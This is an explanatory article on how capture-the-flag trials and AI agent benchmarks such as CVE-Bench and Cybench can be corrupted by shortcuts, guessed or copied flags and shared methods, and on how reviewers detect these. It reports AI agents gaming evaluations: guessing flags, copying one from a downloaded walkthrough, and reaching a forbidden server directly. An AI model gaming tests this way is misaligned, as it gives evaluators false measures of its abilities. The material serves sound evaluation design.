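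- **Separate machines for each arm.** People in the AI arm succeed more often early on, so they leave more open machines for their successors. The chance that nobody among the first *k* users has succeeded is 0.7^*k* in the AI arm and 0.85^*k* in the control arm. Averaged over the five turns, about 61 per cent of the AI arm capture the flag and 37 per cent of the control arm. The measured uplift is 24 points.
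- **Shared machines, in random order.** Everybody has the same chance of inheriting an open machine, whichever arm they belong to, and AI makes a difference only on the machines that are still closed. About 55 per cent of the AI arm and 46 per cent of the control arm capture the flag, for a measured uplift of a little under 10 points.

The same people and the same AI give an uplift of 24 or 10 points, depending on who used which machine. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the comparison between arms also assumes that one participant's result doesn't depend on what other participants did. Reusing a machine violates that assumption.

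What earlier participants leave behind can also make a challenge harder. According to rCTF, one participant on a shared server can alter the vulnerable program, use up the machine's resources or shut the program down, so that later participants no longer face the challenge the author built. Regular resets help, but participants can exploit them too. The repaired version of *Idoriot* wiped its user database every 30 minutes, and the *ICTF 2023* player considered waiting for the next wipe to be the first to register as `admin`.

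### Finding the second way in beforehand

The obvious precaution is to have other people attempt the challenge before the event, but both the DiceCTF author and Sean skipped it. Sean never tried to retrieve his own flag. He only checked that the page accepted the correct flag when he pasted it in, which confirmed the string but did not test how anybody might get it.

Lack of time explains much of this. The rCTF guidance says that challenges can arrive the night before an event with unfinished solution scripts, and it advises organisers to refuse substantial late changes and to rehearse on the real system. Rehearsals mostly catch hosting faults. To find unintended solutions, organisers need testers who don't know the intended one, because anybody who does will naturally follow it.

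Even good testers miss things that a larger group will find. Suppose 2 per cent of people would notice a particular shortcut. Ten testers working independently would all miss it 82 per cent of the time. In a trial of 157 people, the size of RAND's, the chance that at least one participant finds it is 96 per cent. If participants can talk to each other, the one who finds it can tell the rest.

Pilot runs with AI agents are a cheap supplement. Zhu and colleagues found the loophole in the visiting check this way, following a checklist for testing AI agents that recommends pilot experiments. An agent based on GPT-4o, which they considered relatively weak at reasoning, kept succeeding at a complex task that required building a malicious website. When they read what the agent had done, they found that it had gone straight to the server. If a weak solver, whether an agent or a human novice, consistently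 succeeds at a hard task, that is a good reason to look closer. RAND's re-test suggests that running agents through a whole set of challenges now costs a few dollars, so experimenters could do it many times before a trial. Agents won't necessarily find the shortcuts that people find, though, such as looking at a neighbour's screen.

### Closing it

Giving each participant a fresh copy of the machine ensures that they find nothing left behind by others. DiceCTF gave each team its own copy of *unfinished*, whose solution was likely to break the site, and SDCTF gave each user a separate server. For challenges that let participants run their own code, rCTF recommends isolating every connection, with no network access, a read-only file system, and limits on memory and time.

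The copies also have to be identical. A challenge author who builds a machine from whatever software is current may get a different machine next month, so rCTF tells authors to specify the exact version. This matters little in a weekend contest, but RAND's human trial ran for about four months, and in a trial that long, an automatic update halfway through could mean that early and late participants were attempting different challenges. Fresh copies still reproduce any flaw in the original, such as a `flag.txt` in the wrong folder.

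CVE-Bench 2.0 repairs flaws in the original benchmark. Zhu and colleagues set the forbidden server to accept traffic only from the web application, so an agent can no longer visit it directly. They changed the SQL check to require data that an agent can get only by reading the database. The containers now generate secrets when they start, because fixed ones could end up in a model's training data. They also restricted the settings that an agent can change in LoLLMS, so that each task leaves open only what its own vulnerability needs.

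That last repair made the target less realistic. A real installation of that version of LoLLMS has all three vulnerabilities, and a real attacker would use whichever was easiest. The hardened tasks are better at measuring whether an agent can exploit one named vulnerability, but a little worse at measuring whether it can break in by any route. An experimenter has to decide which of the two to measure before closing unintended paths.

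CAISI faced a similar trade-off over internet access. Cutting agents off would stop them from looking up answers, but in hacking tasks they also use the internet to install software and read documentation. CAISI therefore allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites in its cyber tests, while it runs its programming tests fully offline. It also suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and it is adopting the CVE-Bench repairs.

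Repairing a benchmark makes old and new results hard to compare. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tests a hacking agent that improves itself as it works, uses version 2.1.0 of CVE-Bench because the original had validity problems. It lists published CVE-Bench results over time but cautions that the list isn't a controlled leaderboard. Some of those results came from the old checks, and the teams also used different settings and gave their agents different information.

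### Reissued challenges

Organisers sometimes discover an unintended solution after a competition has started. They can't fairly take points from teams that broke no rule, so they commonly leave the original up and add a repaired copy as a new challenge, often with "revenge" in its name. ImaginaryCTF did this with *Idoriot*. *ImaginaryCTF 2023* (2023) reproduces the organisers' notice, which says that the author botched the first version and made it far too easy. The organisers of Cryptoverse CTF 2023 reissued an encryption challenge and apologised for having set the security parameters "definitely too small". The training site pwn.college preserves their apology.

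A reissue has its own problems. If the new version includes its source code, participants can compare it with the old code to find the shortcut and, by elimination, the intended path. The rCTF guidance suggests encrypting the new source code with the old flag as the password, so that only teams that solved the original can read it. Teams that solved the original also have a head start on a second set of points, which was one reason the idekCTF author decided against a reissue after considering one when only two or three teams had solved the challenge. The author could also still see possible ways around the patched version and had no time to test it properly, partly because of a long flight during the contest.

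For an experimenter, the attraction of a reissue is that it gives a rough estimate of how many of the original solves were shortcuts:

share of shortcut solves ≈ 1 − (solvers of the repaired version ÷ solvers of the original)

If 100 teams solve the original and 40 solve the repaired version, the formula gives 60 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because some teams that took the shortcut will find the intended solution once they have to. It could also be lower, because some teams that solved the original properly will run out of time or won't bother to do it again. If the repair also makes the challenge harder in other ways, as the new SQL check in CVE-Bench probably did, the formula counts the solves lost to that difficulty as shortcuts too.

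Asking solvers how they did it avoids these errors, which makes the DiceCTF author's count of two unintended solves out of three more reliable, though three teams are too few to generalise from. In a trial, unlike a contest, the experimenters can give the flawed version to a random half of each arm and the repaired version to the other half, so that nobody attempts both. If 30 per cent solve the flawed version and 18 per cent the repaired one, the flaw adds about 12 points to the completion rate, subject to chance variation. Because the experimenters randomise within each arm, they can also see whether the flaw added as much to the control arm as to the AI arm. But a trial of RAND's size would have only about 40 people in each of the four groups, too few to detect anything but a very common shortcut.

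## Flags that were guessed, copied or looked up

A participant can submit a correct flag without attacking the target, by guessing it, copying it from someone else or finding it published. Experimenters can guard against these shortcuts by controlling how the flag is made, how many tries participants get and who can talk to whom, but repairing the challenge doesn't prevent them.

### How hard a flag is to guess

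If every possible flag is equally likely and the participant never repeats a guess, then

chance of success = distinct guesses ÷ possible flags

The bakery's flag, `flag{yesterdays_bread_half_price}`, is long, but its length does little to stop someone who has worked out the joke from guessing it. *Flag providers*, a page of the rCTF platform's documentation, describes a way to add randomness to a readable phrase. For each team, the platform randomly changes some of the letters to capitals or to digits that resemble them, so one team's flag might contain `bread` and another's `Bre4d`. Each letter that can vary doubles the number of possible flags.

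A phrase with 20 such letters has 2^20, or 1,048,576, variants. Suppose a participant knows the phrase and runs a script that submits ten variants a second for eight hours, the time people had in RAND's trial. The script makes 288,000 guesses and has a 27 per cent chance of finding the right one. If participants are limited to ten tries, the chance is about 0.001 per cent.

If a phrase has fewer than 20 letters to vary, rCTF by default adds ten random hexadecimal characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. That makes about 1.1 trillion possible endings. The script's chance of guessing the right one in eight hours falls to 1 in 3.8 million, and trying them all would take about 3,500 years.

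These figures assume that the server accepts only one string. rCTF also accepts a flag that belongs to another team, and records the solve as cheated. In a trial where 157 people each have a different variant of the same 20-letter phrase, the server would accept 157 strings. The script would hit one of them after about 6,600 guesses on average, which takes 11 minutes, and it would almost certainly be somebody else's. An experimenter who counted every accepted flag would credit the guesser with a solve, and one who relied on the cheating record would wrongly conclude that the guesser had copied the flag from that person. The experimenter could tell that the flag was guessed by checking for thousands of wrong submissions before it.

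### Questions with short answers

Some exercises ask for a fact, such as the port on which a database accepts connections, instead of a long string. A port is a numbered channel for network traffic, and there are only 65,535 of them, so the same script would try them all in under two hours. Anyone who knows a little about networks would start with the usual ones, such as 3306 for MySQL, so the formula understates that person's chance. On a yes-or-no question, a single guess succeeds half the time.

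One challenge in pwn.college's *BYUCTF 2024*, an archive of a contest at Brigham Young University, gave participants a photograph and a story about a letter on its way to a post office. The flag was a street address, exactly as Google Maps lists it. Someone who recognised the town could have tried the address of each post office there.

Organisers can limit tries on such questions, but participants have a reason to get round the limit. camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), by an organiser of BYUCTF 2026, describes a contest that limited tries on its open-source intelligence challenges, where participants find facts from public material. Apart from AI use, the most common cheating the organisers detected was registering a second team to get more tries. Experimenters can avoid this by creating the accounts themselves.

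The way answers are checked can also defeat a limit on guesses. rCTF lets organisers accept any submission that matches a pattern, which is useful when people might write the same address in different ways. Unless the author marks where the pattern must begin and end, it can match any part of the submission. If the answer is a port number, a participant could then paste in a list of every port number and be right on the first try, unless the platform caps the length of a submission.

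The first questions in each of RAND's attack chains are worth checking for guessable answers, because novices gained most from AI there. The published summary by Aguirre and colleagues does not include the answer formats, so it is unclear whether people could have guessed any of the answers. If a question has ten plausible answers and no limit on tries, a novice can get it right just by persisting, and AI may have helped novices partly by motivating them to carry on.

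### Guesses from a language model

AI agents working alone often guess flags. CAISI looked for flag guessing by 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on the 40 Cybench challenges. All 14 tried to guess at least one flag, and some guessed in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked, which is unsurprising if the flags contain even a few arbitrary words or odd spellings. CAISI found the guesses with a language model search tool, which it cautions may have missed some. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI also saw agents guess solutions in its more recent tests.

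People who use AI sometimes submit its guesses as flags. RITSEC CTF, an annual online contest run by a club at Rochester Institute of Technology, ran from 3 to 5 April 2026, according to CTFtime, a website that lists contests. Its rules banned the use of AI to solve challenges. According to sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), by the organiser in charge of the challenges, the clearest sign that a team had broken this rule was an invented flag. A model that knows the flag format but can't solve the challenge will often make up a plausible flag, and a player who doesn't read the model's working will paste it in.

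The organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, most of them for submitting invented flags. They reversed one of about 20 decisions that teams appealed. They mostly checked the top of the scoreboard, so the number of disqualifications doesn't measure how common AI use was, and sylvie.fyi is confident that a full check would have found many more. Some of the invented flags may have been wild guesses by people rather than AI output, although the organisers thought the difference was obvious.

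An invented flag is hardly ever correct, so it won't inflate the flag count in a trial, but it could lower the count in the AI arm. If experimenters allow only ten tries, a participant who has submitted ten flags invented by a chatbot can't submit the real one after finding it. A higher limit adds little risk of a lucky guess. With 100 tries, somebody who knows the 20-letter phrase still has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of guessing its spelling.

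### Copying in picoCTF 2014

The most informative count of copied flags comes from picoCTF 2014, a 12-day online contest with 66 challenges. The 3,185 eligible teams were made up of 9,738 American middle and high school students. The organisers automatically generated 100 versions of each of ten challenges and assigned the versions to teams at random (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015, *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*). Every version had its own flag. In one challenge, a program added a new flag to a fixed message and encrypted the result by shifting each letter a random number of places along the alphabet.

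The organisers could then recognise a copied flag. If a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own version but right for another, it had probably got that flag from somewhere else. This method could not detect copying between two teams with the same version, but only about one pair in a hundred shared a version.

Teams submitted 127,412 flags to the ten challenges, and 1,081 of them, or 0.8 per cent, belonged to another version of the challenge. Many were repeated tries by the same team. Counting each team once per challenge leaves 530 cases, involving 460 teams, or 14 per cent of those competing. In 68 per cent of the cases, the team later solved the challenge itself.

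The server rejected every one of these copies, so none became a false solve. In an ordinary contest, where all teams have the same flag, they would have scored. The figure of 0.8 per cent would then be misleading, because its denominator includes about 111,000 wrong answers, while an experimenter counts solves. If the copies had counted alongside the 16,604 correct submissions, they would have made up about 3 per cent of all solves, though the share varied widely between challenges. The last column below gives the share for each challenge, calculated by adding the copying teams that never solved it to the teams that did.

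| Challenge | Teams that solved it | Copying cases | Copying teams that later solved it | Copies as a share of solves, had they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Comment | 2,952 | 3 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Tyrannosaurus Hex | 3,210 | 79 | 98.7% | 2.5% |
| Javascrypt | 1,719 | 124 | 75.0% | 7% |
| Substitution | 1,677 | 165 | 69.1% | 10% |
| Repeated XOR | 182 | 56 | 25.0% | 25% |
| Block | 35 | 0 | – | 0% |

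On *Repeated XOR*, an encryption challenge that few teams could solve, a quarter of the solves would have been copies. But there were none on *Block*, the hardest of the ten challenges, and Burket and colleagues found no obvious link between copying and difficulty. They suspect that copying depends on how much work it saves and how easy the flag is to pass on. *No Comment* was easy, and its flag ended in 40 random characters, which would be tedious to read aloud. The flag for *Substitution* was the title of a Disney song. The decrypted message showed the title without spaces, and most teams that decrypted it submitted it that way. Submissions of another team's song were four times more likely to include the spaces, which suggests that students had heard the title from someone.

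Burket and colleagues also tried to trace each of the 530 cases by hand. They could explain three quarters of them, either by a flag posted in public or by an earlier solve from another team at the same school. Same-school copying accounted for 71 per cent of the explained cases. A third of those copies came within 20 minutes of the original solve, and 13 per cent within the same minute, which fits teachers' reports to the organisers that whole classes played together.

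Two public leaks accounted for most of the remaining copying. Five days into the contest, a player began posting videos of his solutions on YouTube, and submissions of his *Javascrypt* flag by teams with other versions rose sharply. For *Repeated XOR*, a student asked for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the replies eventually included the flag. That leaked flag was used in 47 of the 56 copying cases on the challenge, and only 13 per cent of the teams that submitted it ever solved the challenge themselves. The organisers could usually tell from the separate flags which team had leaked, and could ask it to take the flag down.

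Some of the 530 cases weren't ordinary copying. In one school, the keenest students formed a new team after class and entered flags they had already captured on their old team. Most of the players were teenage beginners who had nearly two weeks to talk to each other. Burket and colleagues suspect that fewer teams share flags in other contests, and adults in a supervised trial probably copy even less. The picoCTF figures are therefore better evidence of how copying happens than of how common it is elsewhere.

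### What separate flags cost

Generating a separate version of a challenge for each participant creates new ways for it to go wrong. In *ZOR*, another of the ten, the program encrypted a message with a random key between 0 and 255. One version got the key 0, which leaves the message unchanged, so teams with that version could read the flag directly. They submitted more than two right answers for each wrong one, while teams with the other versions submitted about ten wrong answers for each right one.

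A server can also reject a correct flag, as happened in *Internet Inspection*. When the grader removed stray formatting from submissions, it also cut off a final "t" or "d", which made the correct flag fail in about one version in thirteen. The organisers had solved several versions by hand before the contest without meeting the fault, and they fixed it about 30 minutes after the start. In a trial with 40 people per arm, a fault this common would affect about three people in each arm, enough to hide or imitate a small effect. Experimenters can check for such faults by having a program solve every version beforehand.

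Giving each team its own flag also requires a way to deliver it. In rCTF, every team gets the same challenge descriptions and files, so per-team flags work only if each team has its own running copy of the target, or if the challenge is to steal the flag from an automated visitor that the platform controls. Per-team flags therefore can't be used there for a puzzle that is just a file to download. The picoCTF organisers avoided this problem by generating the files for each team as well.

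### Copies among students who share one flag

If everybody has the same flag, experimenters have to infer copying from the circumstances. Vykopal and colleagues did this for the 37 students in Singapore whose homework they analysed. They looked for four patterns in the logs:

- **Solves close together.** Over an assignment that lasts weeks, two correct submissions of the same flag within ten minutes are a little suspicious. Two challenges had eight and seven such pairs of students, and the others four or fewer.
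- **A correct flag for the wrong challenge.** This happened eight times. In two of the cases, the flag belonged to a challenge that the student hadn't unlocked yet.
- **Missing downloads.** Six students solved challenges without downloading a file that they needed, in 11 cases altogether.
- **Impossible speed.** The instructors estimated that an expert who made no mistakes would need at least 75 seconds for one challenge in a chain. Seven solves came between 9 and 53 seconds after the previous one.

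The first pattern is weak evidence of copying, as Vykopal and colleagues say, because students in the same class often work at the same hours. The others are harder to explain innocently, especially a flag from a locked challenge, but a student could have received the missing file from a friend and then done the work. When the instructors questioned the students with suspicious records on the second assignment, three admitted to using other people's flags. Some of the rest said they had discussed the approach in a group and then each solved the challenge alone, which a log of flags and times can't confirm or rule out.

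In *Cheat Detection In Cyber Security Capture The Flag Games*, Chetwyn and Erdődi (2021) checked whether participants who reached the flag had taken the steps needed to get there. For each web challenge, they listed the required steps in order and the trace each one leaves in the web server's records. Their program searches backwards through the records of everyone who reached the flag and marks a participant as suspicious if a step is missing or out of order. In one challenge, participants find a file that lists hidden folders, visit two of those folders in turn, and reach a form that returns the flag. Someone who goes straight to the second folder has probably learnt its name from another person.

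In their test, the program made no mistakes, but the test covered only four challenges, each with one simulated honest participant and one simulated cheater, both played by the researchers. A program that caught only half of all cheaters would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four. The simulated cheaters also skipped steps, which is what the program was built to detect. Chetwyn and Erdődi report that an earlier system of this kind, by Kakouros, at first reached only 75 per cent accuracy because it failed to log some events. A real participant who guessed the folder's name, or found a valid route that the researchers hadn't written down, would also look like a cheater.

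BYUCTF shows that a total number of bans is a poor measure of copying. Its organisers banned 65 teams in 2026 before they had ten clean teams for the top of the leaderboard. The first 21 bans came before they reached a single clean team, or very nearly. The 65 include teams that used AI, which the rules forbade, teams that shared flags and teams that ran several accounts, and camel4.dev gives no separate count for flag sharing. Most of the banned teams lost their place because of one member. The organisers disqualified very few teams in 2025, but the author admits that they may not have been looking.

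### Answers on the internet

An agent can copy a flag from a published solution. Players and organisers often post solutions to the past contests behind Cybench, and CAISI found four solves in which an agent had used one. GPT-5 did this in three of them and o3 in one, while none of the other nine models in that comparison succeeded this way. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", which begins every flag from that contest, and found the answer. CAISI ran some models more often than others, so the counts don't show how often each model succeeds this way, and four cases are too few to rank GPT-5 and o3.

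Human exams have the same problem. Chetwyn and Erdődi cite the Offensive Security Certified Professional exam, a practical test for aspiring penetration testers. In 2019, a former candidate published solutions to its challenges, and some of those challenges reportedly still appeared in later exams. Experimenters can lower this risk by writing new challenges or at least replacing the flags in old ones. The flag GPT-5 downloaded would have failed if the challenge had been given a new one, but the walkthrough would still have described the attack.

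### Sharing a method

A flag generated for one participant shows only whose copy of the target it came from. Suppose every participant has a separate bakery site, and one of them tells a friend to type `manager' -- ` into the name box. The friend captures a flag that nobody else has and passes every check on it. The friend could also give someone else the site's address and let them carry out the attack. The two Birmingham students who had their own flags but plagiarised their written answers would also have passed these checks.

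Chetwyn and Erdődi concede that their program also can't attribute cheating when participants share information. A participant who repeats all of a friend's steps in order leaves a record that looks honest.

Changing the task itself for each participant would make a borrowed method less useful. Burket and colleagues built prototypes of such tasks, including one that generates programs whose input has to meet different sets of conditions. They left the prototypes out of the contest because they couldn't be sure that the versions were equally hard. That problem may be solvable for beginners' exercises, which are mostly practice at carrying out a known attack. But an expert's challenge usually depends on one surprising idea, and anyone who has heard it has most of the solution, even if the details change.

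### Sharing between the arms of a trial

A copied flag gives a team unearned points in a contest and pushes other teams down the ranking, while in a trial it can bias the result. If participants with AI pass flags or methods to participants without it, the control group gets some of the benefit of AI, and the measured uplift falls.

In the earlier example, 45 per cent of people solve a challenge with AI and 30 per cent without it, an uplift of 15 points. Suppose everyone has one friend in the trial, friends succeed or fail independently, and whoever gets the flag or the method passes it on. A participant then ends up with a flag unless both they and their friend fail.

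If one friend in each pair is in the AI arm and the other is not, both fail 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5 per cent of the time. So 61.5 per cent of each arm capture the flag, and the measured uplift is zero. If friends are always in the same arm, about 70 per cent capture the flag with AI and 51 per cent without it. The measured uplift is then about 19 points, because people in the AI arm copy from friends who are more likely to succeed. If each person is randomly assigned separately, about half of the pairs are split between the arms, and the measured uplift is a little over 9 points.

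Few groups share that freely. If only one pair in five shares, the random assignment gives about 14 points, and sampling error in a trial of RAND's size would be much larger than the difference. The risk is greater when participants know each other well, as students on the same course do, or when a trial lasts for months, as RAND's did. If such a trial reuses its challenges, people from the first sessions can tell later participants what to expect.

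Participants in the AI arm may also pass the AI's help to the other arm. One of them can put a friend's question to the chatbot and send back the answer, and the friend then captures a personal flag by typing in the commands. Rules against this are hard to enforce remotely. LakeCTF's organisers concede in *The no-LLM policy* that determined players can get round the rules against flag sharing and outside help as long as they play on their own machines. Experimenters can enforce such rules more easily because they can supply the machines, supervise the room and schedule friends for the same session, so that neither has finished before the other starts.

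They could also assign whole classes or groups of friends to the same arm. That keeps help from passing between arms, but it allows the exaggeration in the second case above, since friends in the AI arm still have more to share. It also makes the trial less precise, because people in one class tend to do similarly well. 157 participants in ten classes therefore provide a good deal less information than 157 strangers.

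## How experiments check the solution path

Experimenters can detect copied flags by giving each participant a different one, but this doesn't show whether a participant borrowed someone else's method or read the flag in a forgotten setup file. Detecting those cases requires evidence of what the participant did. Experimenters can ask the participant to explain the solution, repeat it on a changed challenge, or submit the attack for testing. They can also record the session and have experts or language models review the record.

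### Asking the participant for proof

Participants can write a short account of how they got the flag in a few minutes, and reading it takes about as long. Someone who found the flag in a setup file will often say so, because they broke no rule and have nothing to hide. Write-ups are much less reliable when participants do have something to hide. Two of the Birmingham students had genuine flags but plagiarised explanations, and a chatbot can now easily write a fluent account of an injection that never happened.

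In a misuse study, it is better to ask participants what they typed, in what order, and what the site returned than to ask why the attack works. A participant who pasted in a chatbot's line without understanding it would be unable to explain the attack, even though the solve should count.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a hacking competition run with language models. Besides explaining their solutions, teams declared how much of the work they had left to the AI and submitted their chat logs and their agents' step-by-step records. Logs are harder to invent than a written explanation, but a team can still leave out a conversation in which a friend sent the answer. Experimenters can prevent such omissions by supplying the chatbot accounts and keeping the logs themselves.

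Experimenters can also ask a participant who solved the challenge to solve a slightly different version. For example, a second bakery site might strip double dashes out of anything typed into the login form. A participant who copied the first flag would get no help from it, and one who borrowed the line `manager' -- ` would have to find another way to switch off the password check, with the chatbot's help if their arm allows it. The variant must not repeat the original's flaws, though. If the setup file is still there, anyone who read it the first time can read it again.

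This check takes up a lot of participants' time, and some honest solvers will fail it, in some cases because they are tired. Suppose 30 of 37 people solved the original properly and the other seven took shortcuts. If 80 per cent of the honest solvers manage the variant and none of the others do, 24 people pass and 13 fail, which is nearly twice the number who took shortcuts.

Experimenters can replay an attack if participants hand it in as a script or a list of commands. They run it on a clean copy of the target that holds a new flag. An attack that retrieves the new flag works on that machine. Someone who copied or guessed the old flag has no attack to submit. A replay also catches attacks that depended on an earlier intruder, as in RAND's re-test, where Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another's progress.

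Replaying an attack on a clean copy of an exercise won't reveal a flaw that the copy also contains, since a script that reads `flag.txt` will print the new flag as readily as the old one. A replay also can't show who wrote the attack. Many people attack by hand, clicking through web pages, so requiring a script for every solve would fail novices who can't write one, even though the trial may not be measuring that skill. Experts could write the script from a recording, but this would take up their time. Some genuine attacks also work only intermittently. If one works half the time, a single replay wrongly rejects it half the time, but five attempts all fail only about 3 per cent of the time.

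### Checkpoints along the way

Checkpoints are intermediate results that experimenters expect on the way to the flag. RAND's split questions recorded some of these through participants' answers. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took them from the session record instead. In their test, DeepRed, an AI agent works alone from an attacker's computer to break into a vulnerable machine. For each of ten challenges, they turned a public solution into a list of yes-or-no milestones, such as finding a password, getting a command line on the target, and gaining administrator rights. The agent gets credit for reaching a milestone, whichever tool it used.

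They introduced partial credit because no agent captured the final flag of any challenge in preliminary tests. Checkpoints separated the ten models, which completed between 5 and 35 per cent of them on average. A price cap excluded the most expensive models from the comparison. Checkpoints can also be used to check solves. If a participant submits the flag but the record contains no sign of a password, command-line access or administrator rights, someone should find out where the flag came from.

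Scoring checkpoints by hand is slow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each of 60 session records to two of four human raters, with the agents' names removed. At first a record often took several hours, and later less than one. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

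A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The human raters averaged 0.78.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then tried to automate the scoring. One language model summarised each record, and another read the summary and decided which checkpoints the agent had reached. The best pairing agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.72, nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other, and took minutes per record. But it was the best of twelve pairings compared on the same human ratings, so the figure is probably slightly too high. When a different model wrote the summaries, the same judge's kappa fell to −0.26, worse than chance. They suggest that a poor summary loses or distorts the technical evidence before the judge sees it. Checking automated scoring therefore means testing the summaries as well as the verdicts.

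Checkpoints taken from one published solution can penalise people who find another. A write-up may skip steps or describe only one of several routes, and a participant who takes an unlisted route will seem to have missed every checkpoint. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route, though they found no cases of this problem in their manual review. Their agents rarely got far enough to find many alternative routes. A large group of people working for hours would probably find more, and checkpoints would have to be added during the trial.

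### Recording everything

The ASCEND project at SRI, an American research institute, tests whether defenders can exploit attackers' biases. SRI wanted to know which path people chose, so it recorded far more than whether they got the flag. *SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) describes four online events in which hackers recruited through clubs, conferences and social media each attempted ten time-limited challenges. Each bias had its own pair of challenges, and each challenge had one version with the feature meant to trigger the bias and one without it.

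One pair tested confirmation bias, the tendency to stick with an early belief and overlook evidence against it. In one of the challenges, participants had an ordinary account on a machine and needed administrator rights to read the flag. The administrator's password was in a hidden place that a standard scanning tool would find. In the version with the trigger, participants received a report from that tool that was cut off halfway and pointed to a well-known flaw in Linux. This version tested whether they would keep attacking that flaw or run the scan again and find the password.

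The planted information made the odds of biased behaviour 13 times as high. If 20 per cent of people would have behaved that way anyway, this would raise the share to about 76 per cent. A count of captured flags can't measure this effect, since people who wasted an hour on the wrong flaw and people who went straight to the password may both capture the flag.

Other results show how easily experimenters can misjudge what participants will do. In a challenge testing whether people prefer to search the files of individuals or of teams, 72 per cent worked through the folders from left to right, and the intended trigger had no significant effect. In another, SRI expected that showing participants a military hierarchy would draw them towards senior officers, but those who saw it chose fewer high-ranking targets than those who didn't.

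To see all this, SRI recorded each participant's screen, terminal, keystrokes, mouse, clipboard and network traffic, along with the target machines' logs. The web server logs are especially useful for checking solves because they contain the data the server sent, including flags. If a participant submits a flag that the target never sent them, it came from somewhere else. A program can easily check every solve this way, but the check misses cases where the target sent the flag for the wrong reason, such as in a file the builder forgot to delete.

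Recordings are harder to review than to store. IARPA (2025) lists 2.8 terabytes of data from an experiment in which 20 skilled attackers each worked for two eight-hour days, or about 140 gigabytes a person. A trial the size of RAND's, with 157 people working up to eight hours each, could produce 1,256 hours of video, which would take one person more than seven months to watch full-time. Reviewers can avoid most of that viewing by watching only sessions that ended in a flag and using the terminal record to find the relevant moments.

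An expert with a full recording can catch nearly every kind of shortcut taken on the participant's computer, including ones nobody anticipated. The expert can't see a neighbour's screen, a phone under the desk or a conversation over lunch. At most, the recording will show the participant entering a correct command with no sign of how they worked it out, and it would look the same if they already knew the technique.

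### Automated review at CAISI

Tests of AI agents produce too many transcripts for people to read, and spot checks easily miss rare behaviour. CAISI therefore built a system in which language models read the transcripts and people check the findings. Its published account is the most detailed description of how to run such a review, but it covers only agents working alone.

CAISI deliberately began with reviewing models that raised too many alarms. Some early instructions were to report any internet search, or any successful solve that differed from the expected solution. People then read the reported cases and tightened the definition of cheating. A person can check a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody looks for a cheat that the system never reported. The reviewing models also returned the numbers of the suspicious messages so people could go straight to them. CAISI kept the human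 verdicts to test later versions of the system.

The reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them the outcome. They also mistook legitimate solves for unintended ones, especially in hacking challenges, where authors hide flags in many different ways. Their reliability improved significantly once they had the challenge author's write-up and solution files. CAISI also added examples for each benchmark of behaviour that does and doesn't count as cheating.

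Several models reviewed each transcript independently. During development, CAISI looked for transcripts where the models disagreed, which often meant that a rule was unclear, and rewrote the unclear rules. In the finished system, CAISI combines the models' scores, which gives a graded level of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

Some of the false alarms came from CAISI's instructions to the agents. Under the old CVE-Bench rules, a reviewer could reasonably report an agent that had only downloaded the program's source code. When CAISI narrowed the rules and separated them from hints and suggestions, the number of false alarms fell.

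CAISI also recommends enforcing the rules, since otherwise models that ignore them get higher scores. If violations are rare, evaluators can find and discard those runs after the test. If they are common, CAISI suggests building a judge into the scoring that automatically marks those runs as failures. The choice affects the score. If an agent gets six flags in 20 attempts, two of them by breaking a rule, discarding those two runs leaves four solves in 18 attempts (22 per cent), while counting them as failures gives four in 20 (20 per cent).

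Automatic failure also means that no person catches the reviewer's mistakes. That is acceptable across thousands of agent runs, where a small error rate barely changes the total. In a human trial, each solve may shift the result by more than a percentage point, so a person should confirm every disqualification.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Even a good reviewer can be wrong about a large share of the solves it rejects. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of shortcuts and wrongly raises an alarm on 5 per cent of honest solves. Then

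share of alarms that are right = (0.90 × shortcuts) ÷ (0.90 × shortcuts + 0.05 × honest solves)

| | 12 shortcuts in 35 solves | 2 shortcuts in 20 solves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solves | 23 | 18 |
| Shortcuts that raise an alarm | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Honest solves that raise an alarm | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| All alarms | 11.95 | 2.7 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 67% |
| Shortcuts missed | 1.2 | 0.2 |

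The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but its alarms are less trustworthy in the second because shortcuts are rarer there, so a larger share of the alarms are false. If none of 20 solves used a shortcut, it would still raise one false alarm on average. The two columns could be the two arms of one trial, in which case experimenters who trusted every alarm would be right nine times out of ten in one arm and two times out of three in the other.

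A majority vote of three such reviewers catches 97 per cent of shortcuts and misclassifies 0.7 per cent of honest solvers. In the second column, about 94 per cent of the alarms would then be right. But this assumes that the reviewers err independently, and language models often don't. If the author's write-up leaves out a valid alternative route, all three may reject everyone who took it.

Human confirmation is more dependable, and here it takes little time. The 55 solves in the table produce about 15 alarms. A person who reads those sessions can clear the two honest solvers among them, but will not see the one or two shortcuts that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer instead flags 99 per cent of shortcuts and 30 per cent of honest solvers, the person has to read about 26 sessions and will almost certainly see every shortcut. With so few solves, people might as well read them all. Automated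 review is more useful when there are thousands.

### Reviews that look for something else

The UK institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at 71 hacking challenges. The review mostly found reasons why scores were too low. One model refused the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. An experimenter who counted wrong submissions as guesses would have concluded that the model was guessing recklessly. Other models gave up, told the user what to do next, or asked for help.

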